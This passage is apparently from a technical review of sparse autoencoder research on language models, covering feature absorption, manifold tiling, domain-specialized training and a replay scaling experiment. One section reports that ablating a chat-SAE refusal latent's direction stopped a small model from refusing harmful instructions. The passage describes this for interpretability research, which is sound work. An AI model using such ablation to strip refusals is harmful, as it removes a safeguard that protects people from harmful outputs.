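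$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

If both features are present on 5% of tokens and the general one appears alone on another 20%, the average activity is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Training on reconstruction and sparsity therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

The team confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on 100 million synthetic activations built from only four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only together with another (the general one), the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The specific feature appeared about 5 million times in training, and the dictionary had a latent for every feature, so neither a lack of data nor a lack of width caused the failure. More training data would help an SAE minimize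 this loss, but the solution with the lowest loss includes absorption.

Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In another toy run, the specific feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The general latent then fired at about two-thirds of its usual strength when both features were present. The team calls this partial absorption. A researcher who checks only whether a latent fires would not notice it.

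Ordinary splitting causes less trouble than absorption. Another Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Together they detect the letter much better than either does alone, and a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered among latents for particular words, and a researcher can't tell from the main latent which words it misses.

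Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, including TopK SAEs. The rate rose as dictionaries became wider and as fewer latents were active at once. Width probably matters because a wider dictionary has more word-specific latents that can activate in place of a broader one. Widening a dictionary can therefore give rare concepts their own latents while making the latents for broad concepts less reliable. The measured rates are likely too low, because the test counts a case only if none of the main latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

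A concept can therefore look covered even when its latent misses many cases. A latent could pass the coverage test used on Claude 3 Sonnet and still miss many other mentions of the concept. Tests with labelled data can be lenient too. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with an explicit hierarchy of latents, counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision passes that test if it catches just over a quarter of the cases. This shows that the dictionary contains something related to the concept, but a use such as monitoring for deception would need much higher recall.

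### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may need more than one direction, although the discussion so far has treated each as a single direction that is either present or absent. In GPT-2, the activations for the seven weekdays lie roughly on a circle. Bussmann and Leask report that their SAE with 768 latents has one weekday latent, while the one with 49,152 has a separate latent for each day. The direction of the single latent is close to the average of the seven directions.

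Unlike the days of the week, a concept that varies continuously has no natural number of parts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study concepts whose possible values form a manifold (a curve or curved surface) in activation space. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Increasing the number of latents from four to 24 shortened the arc each one covered and slightly lowered the loss, which kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents on that one circle. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling, and they worry that an SAE may keep tiling common concepts instead of learning rare ones.

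Their model treats training as a decision about how to divide $N$ latents among features. It ranks the features from most to least common and makes two assumptions. The $i$th feature occurs with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

and an SAE that spends $n$ latents on a feature has a loss on it of

$$L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means that features become rare quickly down the list, so each new one reduces the total loss very little. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a feature already in the dictionary falls slowly, and more latents keep helping for a long time. The best division minimizes the sum of $p_i L(n_i)$. Let $D$ be the number of features that receive at least one latent. Then

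$$D \propto N \quad \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \quad \text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, tiling takes up a roughly constant share of the dictionary, and doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features found. If $\beta$ is smaller, the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. For example, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, 100 times as many latents would find only about 20 times as many features.

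A single manifold feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold and a single latent could fully capture each of the others. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

These formulas do not include the amount of training text because the model assumes that the SAE reaches the best division of its latents. If a real SAE met the harmful condition, more text would move it closer to that division without freeing any latents for rare concepts.

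Neither exponent has a reliable estimate for a real language model. To estimate $\beta$, the team trained SAEs on artificial surfaces. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ at about 0.05. That is low enough to meet the harmful condition under most guesses about $\alpha$. But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, which corresponds to a feature that always has the same strength. When the team let the strength vary, which it considers more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. At that rate, an eight-dimensional feature would use about 16 latents, leaving the rest of the dictionary for other features.

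The estimates of $\alpha$ are weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponent −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They took these exponents to mean that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. That seems inconsistent with their own formula, in which the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$. By that formula, $\alpha$ would be about −0.26 and −0.43, which would put these SAEs on the harmless side. Absorption and tiling also distort how often latents fire, so the exponents may be a poor guide to the underlying features. A more speculative estimate, from how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

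The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet cannot settle the question either. In this theoretical model, the rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the harmful one. The rule's threshold falls roughly as $1/N$, which fits the harmless case if $\alpha$ is near zero and the harmful case if $\beta$ is near zero.

If latents tile a low-dimensional surface, though, many of them should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When the team examined these pairs in an SAE with about 262,000 latents, the neighbour in each pair never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the two latents were not dividing a surface between them. This check would miss tiling on a surface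 with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can lie fairly far apart.

On this evidence, SAEs for language models probably don't meet the harmful condition. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, though they think the result with varying strength is probably the best argument against the worry. Their model also assumes that features lie at right angles and that each latent is used for only one feature, which absorption violates.

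### The error that more width does not remove

Gao and colleagues had to include an irreducible term to fit the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, but a fitted curve cannot show what that error consists of. In 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark examined SAE error directly in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each token, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation and measured how much of the difference a linear function of that activation could predict.

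The test is informative because a missing latent leaves an error that is roughly linear in the activation $x$. If the dictionary lacks a latent for a unit direction $d$, the reconstruction omits the component of $x$ along $d$, so the error is roughly $(d \cdot x)\,d$. Errors with more complicated causes, such as an encoder that turns on the wrong latents, are harder to predict with a linear function of $x$.

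A linear function predicted about half of the error, and another predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size from token to token. As dictionaries became wider at the same sparsity, the predictable part shrank and the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Wide and narrow SAEs also did badly on mostly the same text. If half of the error is unpredictable, extra width could raise an SAE's EV from 80% to about 90% at best.

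The unpredictable half doesn't seem to be made up of undiscovered concepts. Engels and colleagues found signs that it contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and SAEs they trained on the unpredictable half performed worse. It still accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the language model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tests two ways to reduce nonlinear error, the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that can't be predicted linearly from the input activation. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate search than the encoder's reduced this error only very slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Using the output of SAEs at earlier layers to help predict the activation reduced it more.

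A rare concept with no latent would normally add to the predictable half, which wider dictionaries do reduce. But the size of that half, like EV, is an average over ordinary text, so it does not indicate how many such concepts are missing.

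## Training on chosen text to recover rare concepts

The extra latents in a wider dictionary trained on general text learn whatever reduces the loss on that text, which may not include the concept a researcher wants. The researcher can instead train the SAE on text where that concept is more common. If a concept occurs once per billion tokens of web text but once per million tokens of a chosen corpus, the chosen corpus supplies the same number of examples in a thousandth of the text.

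The SAE might also need a smaller dictionary. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applies to a concept's frequency in the SAE's own training text, the SAE would need about a million alive latents, instead of a billion, to have one for this concept. With a thousandth of the latents and a thousandth of the text, training would take a millionth of the compute.

That estimate is optimistic. The rule may partly reflect the language model's own training text, which choosing SAE data cannot change. The rule also comes from general text and may take a different form in a narrow corpus. Selecting text also does not create new examples. A trillion tokens of web text contain only about 1,000 mentions of a concept that appears once per billion tokens, and researchers have to find those mentions before they can train an SAE on them.

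### Chat text and refusals

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE's training text matters by changing only the text. They trained two SAEs for the small language model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile and the other on the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

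Kissane and colleagues compared how well the Pile SAE and the chat SAE captured refusal. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. They computed it from 64 pairs of instructions and tried to rebuild it from each SAE's latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

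That single latent in the chat SAE fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The closest latent in the Pile SAE fires on harmful words such as "bomb", wherever they occur. Kissane and colleagues also removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction stopped refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. They suggest that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of this size is too small to include a latent for them.

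Another SAE, trained only on the users' side of the conversations, also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE, with 100 million training tokens instead of 400 million. The choice of text mattered more than the choice between the base and chat models. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

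The main comparison uses the same language model throughout, so the model's own training cannot explain the difference. This is better evidence than the Claude 3 Sonnet curves that a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text affects whether the SAE recovers it, but it covers only one concept in one small model, with one SAE per corpus. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether a wider SAE trained on the Pile would have found the missing refusal latent. SAEs trained on general text can also recover refusal. The Qwen3-Instruct suite was trained on educational web pages and has refusal latents.

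The chat SAE had a higher explained variance than the Pile SAE on chats (81% versus 75%), but a lower one on the Pile (74% versus 81%). Each SAE also used more active latents on the dataset it wasn't trained on.

### Finding text from a few examples

Conversations are easy to collect, but for many concepts a researcher has only a handful of examples. *Decoding Dark Matter*, by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, presents Specialized SAEs, which are designed for this situation. The method searches a large corpus for text similar to the examples, then continues training an existing general SAE on that text.

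For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers. The team searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in several ways. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and picks the texts whose vectors are most similar to the seed's, so it can find relevant pages that use different words.

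A third method, TracIn, estimates how useful a document would be for training by taking the dot product of two gradients of the SAE's loss, one computed on the document and the other on the seed. A large positive value means that a training step on the document would also lower the loss on the seed. Because TracIn takes much more computation, the team first used BM25 or dense retrieval to cut the corpus to 1% of its size, then ranked the remaining documents with TracIn.

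Each search kept 13.9 million tokens. The team then took a general SAE for Gemma 2B with 16,384 latents and trained it for another 1,000 steps on the selected text. This training added no latents, so any latent for a physics concept had to come from changing an existing one. As a control, the team gave the same SAE further training on unselected OpenWebText.

The team scored each SAE by putting its reconstructions back into Gemma and measuring how well Gemma predicted physics text at a given number of active latents. Both versions of TracIn did best, followed by dense retrieval, BM25 and unselected text. Dense retrieval alone came close to TracIn. BM25 did much worse on physics instructions, which have a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so the SAE was probably learning the seed's format as well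 as its subject. The methods ranked in the same order on toxic text.

Muhamed and colleagues measured the recovery of rare concepts by looking at the ten tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output. They grouped the tokens in physics text by frequency and calculated the share of each group that appeared in at least one latent's top ten. The SAE trained on text from dense retrieval covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens than the control did, and many of these tokens were physics terms. This measure is looser than concept coverage, because a latent can promote a rare word without being dedicated to it.

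### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples

Even in a physics corpus, some concepts are much rarer than others, and an average loss still favours the common ones. The team therefore tried a tilted loss, which puts more weight on the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i} \right)$$

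When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The ordinary average is 2, and training on it gives each example a quarter of the weight. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and the worst example has about 95% of the weight.

In a trial on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with SAEs of only 64 latents, a very large tilt reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. Some latents became more specialized and others became broader. When the team added the tilted loss to the physics SAE, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens its latents covered. The team rescaled each SAE's curve to end at 100%, so this result does not show that the total number of covered tokens increased.

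Tilting also made written explanations of the latents better at predicting where the latents fire, while choosing the text alone had not improved the explanations over the control. But the tilted loss takes more computation and can make training unstable. It may also give weight to the wrong examples, since a noisy activation can be hard to reconstruct even if it contains no rare concept.

### Removing gender from a classifier

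Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a Specialized SAE is more useful in practice. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

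The team used SAE latents to find and switch off the parts of the activations that carried gender. The general SAEs had 32,768 latents each and 2 billion tokens of training. To make the specialized versions, the team used five biographies as the seed, retrieved 8 million tokens from the Pile and trained on them once. In some runs it also retrained the classifier after switching off the gender latents, using the original one-sided training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, both overall and for whichever of the four groups (such as male nurses) did worst:

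| Classifier | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| General SAEs | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Specialized SAEs | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| General SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Specialized SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The specialized SAEs raised accuracy for the worst group by 12.5 points, but retraining the classifier cut this advantage to half a point. When the team kept only 4,096 of each SAE's latents, the gap stayed large even after retraining. Accuracy for the worst group was then 57.1% with the cut-down general SAEs and 88.5% with specialized versions of them. Part of that gap may come from further training, which let the specialized SAEs adjust to losing seven-eighths of their latents.

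Gender is also a common concept, so this experiment tests control over a classifier more than the recovery of rare concepts. The team used labels from balanced data to identify which gender latents to switch off, and a researcher facing an unknown bias would not have those labels.

### Changing old latents or adding new ones

Further training can improve reconstruction without producing new latents. A 2024 forum study tested this on Gemma 2B using school and college textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. It compared three ways to build an SAE for a subject: continuing to train a general SAE, training a small SAE from scratch, and training a small SAE only on the errors left by the general one.

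The first two methods were slightly better at preserving the language model's predictions, but the third, a residual SAE, found latents that were rarer in web text and less similar to those in the general SAE. In a blind comparison on mathematics and biology, two raters judged the residual SAE's latents more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch.

Continued training hardly changed the general SAE's encoder, so its latents fired on almost the same text as before. This makes the rare-token result for physics harder to interpret, because that result depends on decoder directions. Training could have moved those directions towards physics words without creating latents that fire specifically on physics concepts. The forum study covered only one model and a few subjects, so its author called the findings tentative.

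Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the residual method on larger models and more text. The general SAE turns an activation $x$ into $\hat{x}$, and the second SAE receives $x$ and learns to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has no fixed offset, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires.

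The team added 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained them on 1 billion tokens each of chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. For an SAE on Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained on educational web pages, EV on Russian text rose from 0.455 to 0.725. On chemistry, it rose from 0.571 to 0.716. The team compared several methods on the UN debates, with the same amount of text for each:

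| Method | EV on general text | EV on UN debates | Active latents on UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.69 | 56 |
| Residual SAE | 0.719 | 0.774 | 61 |
| New latents inside the old SAE | 0.716 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Retraining the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 50 |

Retraining the whole SAE gave the best result on the debates but made it much worse on general text. The residual SAE avoided this because the old latents stayed fixed and the new ones rarely fired on other subjects. Its advantage over adding randomly initialized latents to the old SAE was small. Researchers can also combine several residual SAEs. EV on general text was still 0.715 with all three in use.

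These EV gains may come mostly from common features of each domain. If the frequency rule applied to the added latents, 1,024 of them would recover concepts down to a frequency of about one per thousand tokens of the chosen text. A compound mentioned once per million tokens of chemistry would appear about 1,000 times in the training data but would still be unlikely to get its own latent. Choosing the text reduces the number of latents needed to recover rare concepts, but concepts that are rare even within the domain still require a wider autoencoder.

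### A dictionary for medicine

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue for replacing large general SAEs with a separate SAE for each domain. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 models using 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from exams, about 50 million tokens in total. Their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's at every sparsity level they compared. Gemma Scope used 80 to 330 times as many tokens per SAE.

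Highlighted examples from the medical SAEs include latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear, while those from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get". A linear function of the activation predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, which fits the idea that they were missing fewer latents for medical text.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from choosing medical text. The main comparison doesn't include a general SAE trained with the same recipe on 50 million tokens, so differences in training procedure could also contribute. The exam questions share a fixed layout, and an SAE trained on that layout should reconstruct it well even without better medical latents. The example latents are also selected, and there is no count of how many rare diseases have a latent.

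O'Neill and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their widest dictionary has about 1 million latents but only about 47 training tokens per latent, compared with about 15,000 for the Gemma Scope SAEs of that width. A disease that the exam questions never mention could not have a dedicated latent, however well the SAE reconstructs the text. The researchers propose training on 2 billion or more medical tokens next.

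Lamsiyah and colleagues note that specialized sampling changes the training data while tilting changes the objective, so a method that uses both needs a separate comparison for each. They also recommend giving competing methods the same labels and other information about the target. A researcher's choice of topic or seed examples already gives a specialized SAE information that a general SAE lacks.

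### From tokens to chunks

All the methods above require the researcher to know what to look for. They can be used for chemistry or refusals, but not for a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of. They may also be difficult to use for a concept such as deception, which has no typical vocabulary to search for. Forms of deception unlike the seed examples may never enter the corpus.

*Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, proposes a change to SAE training that doesn't require choosing a topic. An ordinary SAE uses many latents for words and formatting because it reconstructs each token separately. The researchers instead average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE on that average. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average itself. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which encourages the SAE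 to capture information that the two chunks share. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so neither chunk's activations contain information from the other.

The researchers trained each SAE on the same 1 billion tokens of the Pile, with the same width and limit on active latents. They drew 1,000 random latents from each SAE, and for each latent a judge examined ten passages where it fired strongly. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a stable meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain. Of the sampled latents, 34.8% counted as high-level for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE.

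The chunk-level latents also relied less on particular words. When the researchers removed cues such as "wait" from passages that describe abandoning one plan and trying another, Mean-Chunk's latent for backtracking still fired on 66% of them, compared with under 5% for both token-level SAEs. Another test used each SAE's output to find a second passage from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two passages shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level SAE.

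The chunk-level SAEs were trained on the same amount of text but learned from roughly 200 times fewer activations, because the billion tokens formed about 5 million chunks. They still found more high-level latents, which suggests that the choice of training example can matter more than the number of examples.

The effect on rare concepts is less clear. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears in about one 200-token chunk in 5 million, so it is about 200 times more common per training example. But if the concept affects only one activation in the chunk, averaging reduces its strength to 1/200 of the original. A theme that runs through a whole passage keeps most of its strength, so chunk-level training probably suits broad concepts better than rare names and places.

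## How many different activations are needed: the 2026 replay experiment

In most of the runs described so far, an SAE that trained for longer also saw more text, so any improvement could have come from either the extra training or the greater variety of examples. Koriagin and colleagues separated the two by fixing the token budget and varying the number of unique activations. A run with few unique activations used up the rest of its budget by replay, passing repeatedly over the same stored set, called the buffer.

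Earlier advice was to avoid replay. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that training without repeats was important for the best results and listed repeated passes among the likely causes of dead latents, but they gave no figures for either point.

### The design

For the main experiment, Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, about halfway through the model. The text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Each SAE has an average of 32 active latents per token. The 96 SAEs cover every combination of four widths (16K, 32K, 64K and 128K latents), three token budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight buffer sizes.

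The largest buffer equals the whole budget, so the SAE trains on each activation once. The smallest is 1/128 of the budget, so the SAE trains on each activation 128 times. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, the buffers range from 10 million to 1.28 billion activations. For a given width and budget, every run has the same number of training steps, and only the variety of the data changes. The team scored each SAE by its EV on 1 million tokens that were in none of the buffers.

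Very small buffers lowered EV. At the 128-million budget, the SAE with 16K latents reached an EV of 0.580 when it passed 128 times over 1 million activations, compared with 0.639 when it saw 128 million activations once each. Extra width helped only slightly with the 1-million buffer. The SAEs with 32K and 64K latents scored 0.587 and 0.586 with that buffer, compared with 0.661 and 0.665 with no replay.

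### Where the gains stop

EV rose quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues call a buffer saturated if its EV is within 0.005 of the best result for the same width and budget. Each range in the table runs from the smallest saturated buffer they tested to the next size they tested. The last column is the best EV at the largest budget.

| Latents | Unique activations needed, 128 million budget | 640 million budget | 1.28 billion budget | Best EV at 1.28 billion |
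|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 8–16 million | 20–40 million | 20–40 million | 0.653 |
| 32K | 16–32 million | 40–80 million | 40–80 million | 0.681 |
| 64K | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 80–160 million | 0.703 |
| 128K | 16–32 million | 80–160 million | 160–320 million | 0.720 |

With 16K latents, 64 passes over 20 million activations were almost as good as 1.28 billion fresh ones. For the three narrower dictionaries, doubling the training budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations did not change the required buffer size. The widest dictionary was still improving at 640 million, so the buffer size estimated for it at that budget is probably too low.

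Replay can also raise EV. With 16K latents, 64 passes over 20 million activations gave an EV of at least 0.648, compared with 0.639 from a single pass over 128 million. With 128K latents, eight passes over 160 million activations gave at least 0.714, compared with 0.673 from a single pass over 128 million. Those last two runs used similar numbers of unique activations, but the first had ten times as many training steps. An earlier abstract by Koriagin and colleagues, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes quality mainly to the number of unique activations. The replay results support the narrower claim that the number of unique activations limits EV when the buffer is small, and the amount of training limits it once the buffer is large enough.

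This result seems to contradict the 2023 advice, possibly because the SAEs were different. Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which the replay experiment did not test. The BatchTopK runs also included an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which may have prevented some of the damage that Bricken and colleagues attributed to repeated data.

### What replay saves

One activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8 kibibytes at 16-bit precision, so storing 1.28 billion of them takes 9.54 tebibytes. The 20 million needed for 16K latents take 152.6 gibibytes, a 64-fold reduction. The buffer needed for 128K latents takes 1.19 tebibytes, an eightfold reduction. Across all the widths and budgets, the smallest saturated buffer was 8 to 64 times smaller than the full set.

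The savings depend on how much EV a researcher is willing to lose. With 128K latents and a budget of 640 million, the required buffer is 80 million activations at the standard tolerance of 0.005. It rises to 160 million at a tolerance of 0.0025 and falls to 40 million at 0.01.

Replay also requires fewer runs of the language model than generating fresh activations throughout training, which is how the software library documented in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* works. Replay would cut total compute to about a ninth for 16K latents, based on the operation counts used earlier for Gemma Scope and assuming the model runs only as far as layer 15. For 128K latents, the total would fall only to a little over half, because training the SAE takes a larger share of the compute. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

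Replay could save more compute on very large models, because each activation takes more compute to generate. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at about 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. At that rate, ten machines would need about six hours, and a buffer one-eighth the size would cut this to 45 minutes. However, nobody has tested where EV saturates for a model that large. Goodfire expects larger models to need more data because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. It considers tens of millions of tokens enough to train useful SAEs on smaller models, which is consistent with the table, but thinks Kimi K2 needs billions.

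### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the test at layers 5 and 25 of Llama and near the middle of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The SAEs had 32K latents and a budget of 1.28 billion tokens. The best EV ranged from 0.697 to 0.796, but every curve rose and then levelled off. The Qwen runs used TopK SAEs, so they changed both the language model and the type of SAE.

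Another test compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on the same layer of Llama, with 32K latents and a training budget of 640 million activations. All three saturated at 40 million unique activations. JumpReLU reached a higher explained variance, but it used about 100 active latents per token while the other two used 32, so the result doesn't show that JumpReLU is the better design.

The team also replaced the web pages with mathematical text or Python code and tested each SAE on text of the same kind. Python saturated at 40 million activations, the same as web text, and mathematics at 80 million. Restricting the subject therefore did not reduce the number of different activations needed. For mathematics, a buffer of 40 million was fairly close to sufficient, with an EV 0.0065 below the best. The team tested only one width for each subject, so the results don't show whether the requirement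 grows with width for mathematics and Python as it does for web text.

### Interpretability and absorption

Koriagin and colleagues also ran SAEBench on 24 of the SAEs, with 16K to 64K latents and a budget of 640 million. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores were high throughout, but came close to their best only at 40 million unique activations for 16K latents and 160 million for the two larger widths. These buffers are two to four times the size estimated from EV. However, the score differences are small and each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

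On the first-letter test by Karvonen and colleagues, feature absorption worsened with more variety at two of the three widths, 32K and 64K. This may be because more varied text lets the SAE learn more latents for particular words, which then activate in place of the first-letter latents. Koriagin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption. In experiments on three language models, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less absorption than a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Both results fit the earlier finding that the loss itself rewards absorption.

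### A formula for repeated data

To predict how large a buffer an SAE needs, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula for language models that train repeatedly on the same text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues published the formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which they trained more than 400 models with different amounts of repetition. They found that repeating the data a few times raised the loss very little compared with using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

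The formula converts a buffer of $U$ unique activations and a token budget $N_{\text{total}}$ into an effective number of fresh activations. Let $R = N_{\text{total}}/U - 1$ be the number of repeats after the first pass. The first pass counts in full, and the value of each further repeat decays as $e^{-r/R^*}$, where $r$ counts the repeats and $R^*$ sets how quickly their value falls. Adding up this value from 0 to $R$ gives

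$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

If $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, replay is nearly as good as fresh data and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to the full budget. If $R$ is much larger, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $U(1 + R^*)$ and more passes add almost nothing. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives a nearly equivalent formula by assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction $\delta$ less than the one before, which gives $R^* = (1-\delta)/\delta$. An $R^*$ of 8 therefore means each pass is worth about 11% less than the previous one.

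For language models, Muennighoff and colleagues found an $R^*$ of about 15. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted a single value to their SAEs, they got 13.7. The fit improved when they let $R^*$ fall with the number of latents $D$. Their final law is

$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\, D^{-0.486} - 0.440\, N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\, D^{-0.526}$$

The constant 0.760 is the highest EV the fit allows at this layer and sparsity. The two terms subtracted from it are the losses from limited width and limited data. The paper does not state the units of $D$ and $N_{\text{eff}}$. They are presumably thousands of latents and millions of activations, because the formula matches the reported results only with those units. With plain counts, it would give an EV of about 0.76 at every width for the largest budget, while the reported values range from 0.653 to 0.720.

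With these units, $R^*$ is about 24 for 16K latents and 8 for 128K, so wide dictionaries benefit less from replay. For example, take $D = 128$, $U = 160$ and a budget of 1,280. The SAE makes seven repeats after its first pass, and

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 160\left[1 + 8.05\left(1 - e^{-7/8.05}\right)\right] \approx 908$$

Eight passes over 160 million activations therefore have about the same effect as one pass over 908 million fresh ones. The data term is 0.0171, compared with 0.0145 for 1.28 billion fresh activations, so replay lowers EV by about 0.003.

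That loss is smaller than the law's typical error of 0.0048 EV, which is about the same as the tolerance that defines saturation. The buffer chosen using the law matched the one chosen from the measurements in six of the 12 combinations of width and budget, and was twice as large in the other six. A version fitted without the 640-million runs predicted their EV with a typical error of 0.0031. When the team fitted the law to only the three narrower dictionaries, it predicted the 128K results well at the largest budget but less well at the smaller ones, where the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

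### From 128,000 latents to a billion

At the largest budget, the required buffer doubled each time the width doubled, so saturation began near the same number of unique activations per latent at all four widths. That number is about 1,220, based on a buffer of 20 million activations at the 16K width (taken to mean 16,384 latents).

If the ratio held for a billion latents, the SAE would need about 1.2 trillion unique activations. This is our extrapolation, not Koriagin and colleagues', and it assumes a dictionary 7,600 times as wide as the widest one tested. The estimate falls between the two token budgets extrapolated from the GPT-4 run, which were 590 billion under the $n^{0.65}$ law and 2.5 trillion if data grows in proportion to width.

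Storing 1.2 trillion activations at 8 kibibytes each would take about 10 petabytes, less than half of what the first Gemma Scope stored. Compute would be a much larger obstacle than storage. A single pass over the activations would take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly 200 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and eight passes, as in the 128K run, would take about 1,500 times.

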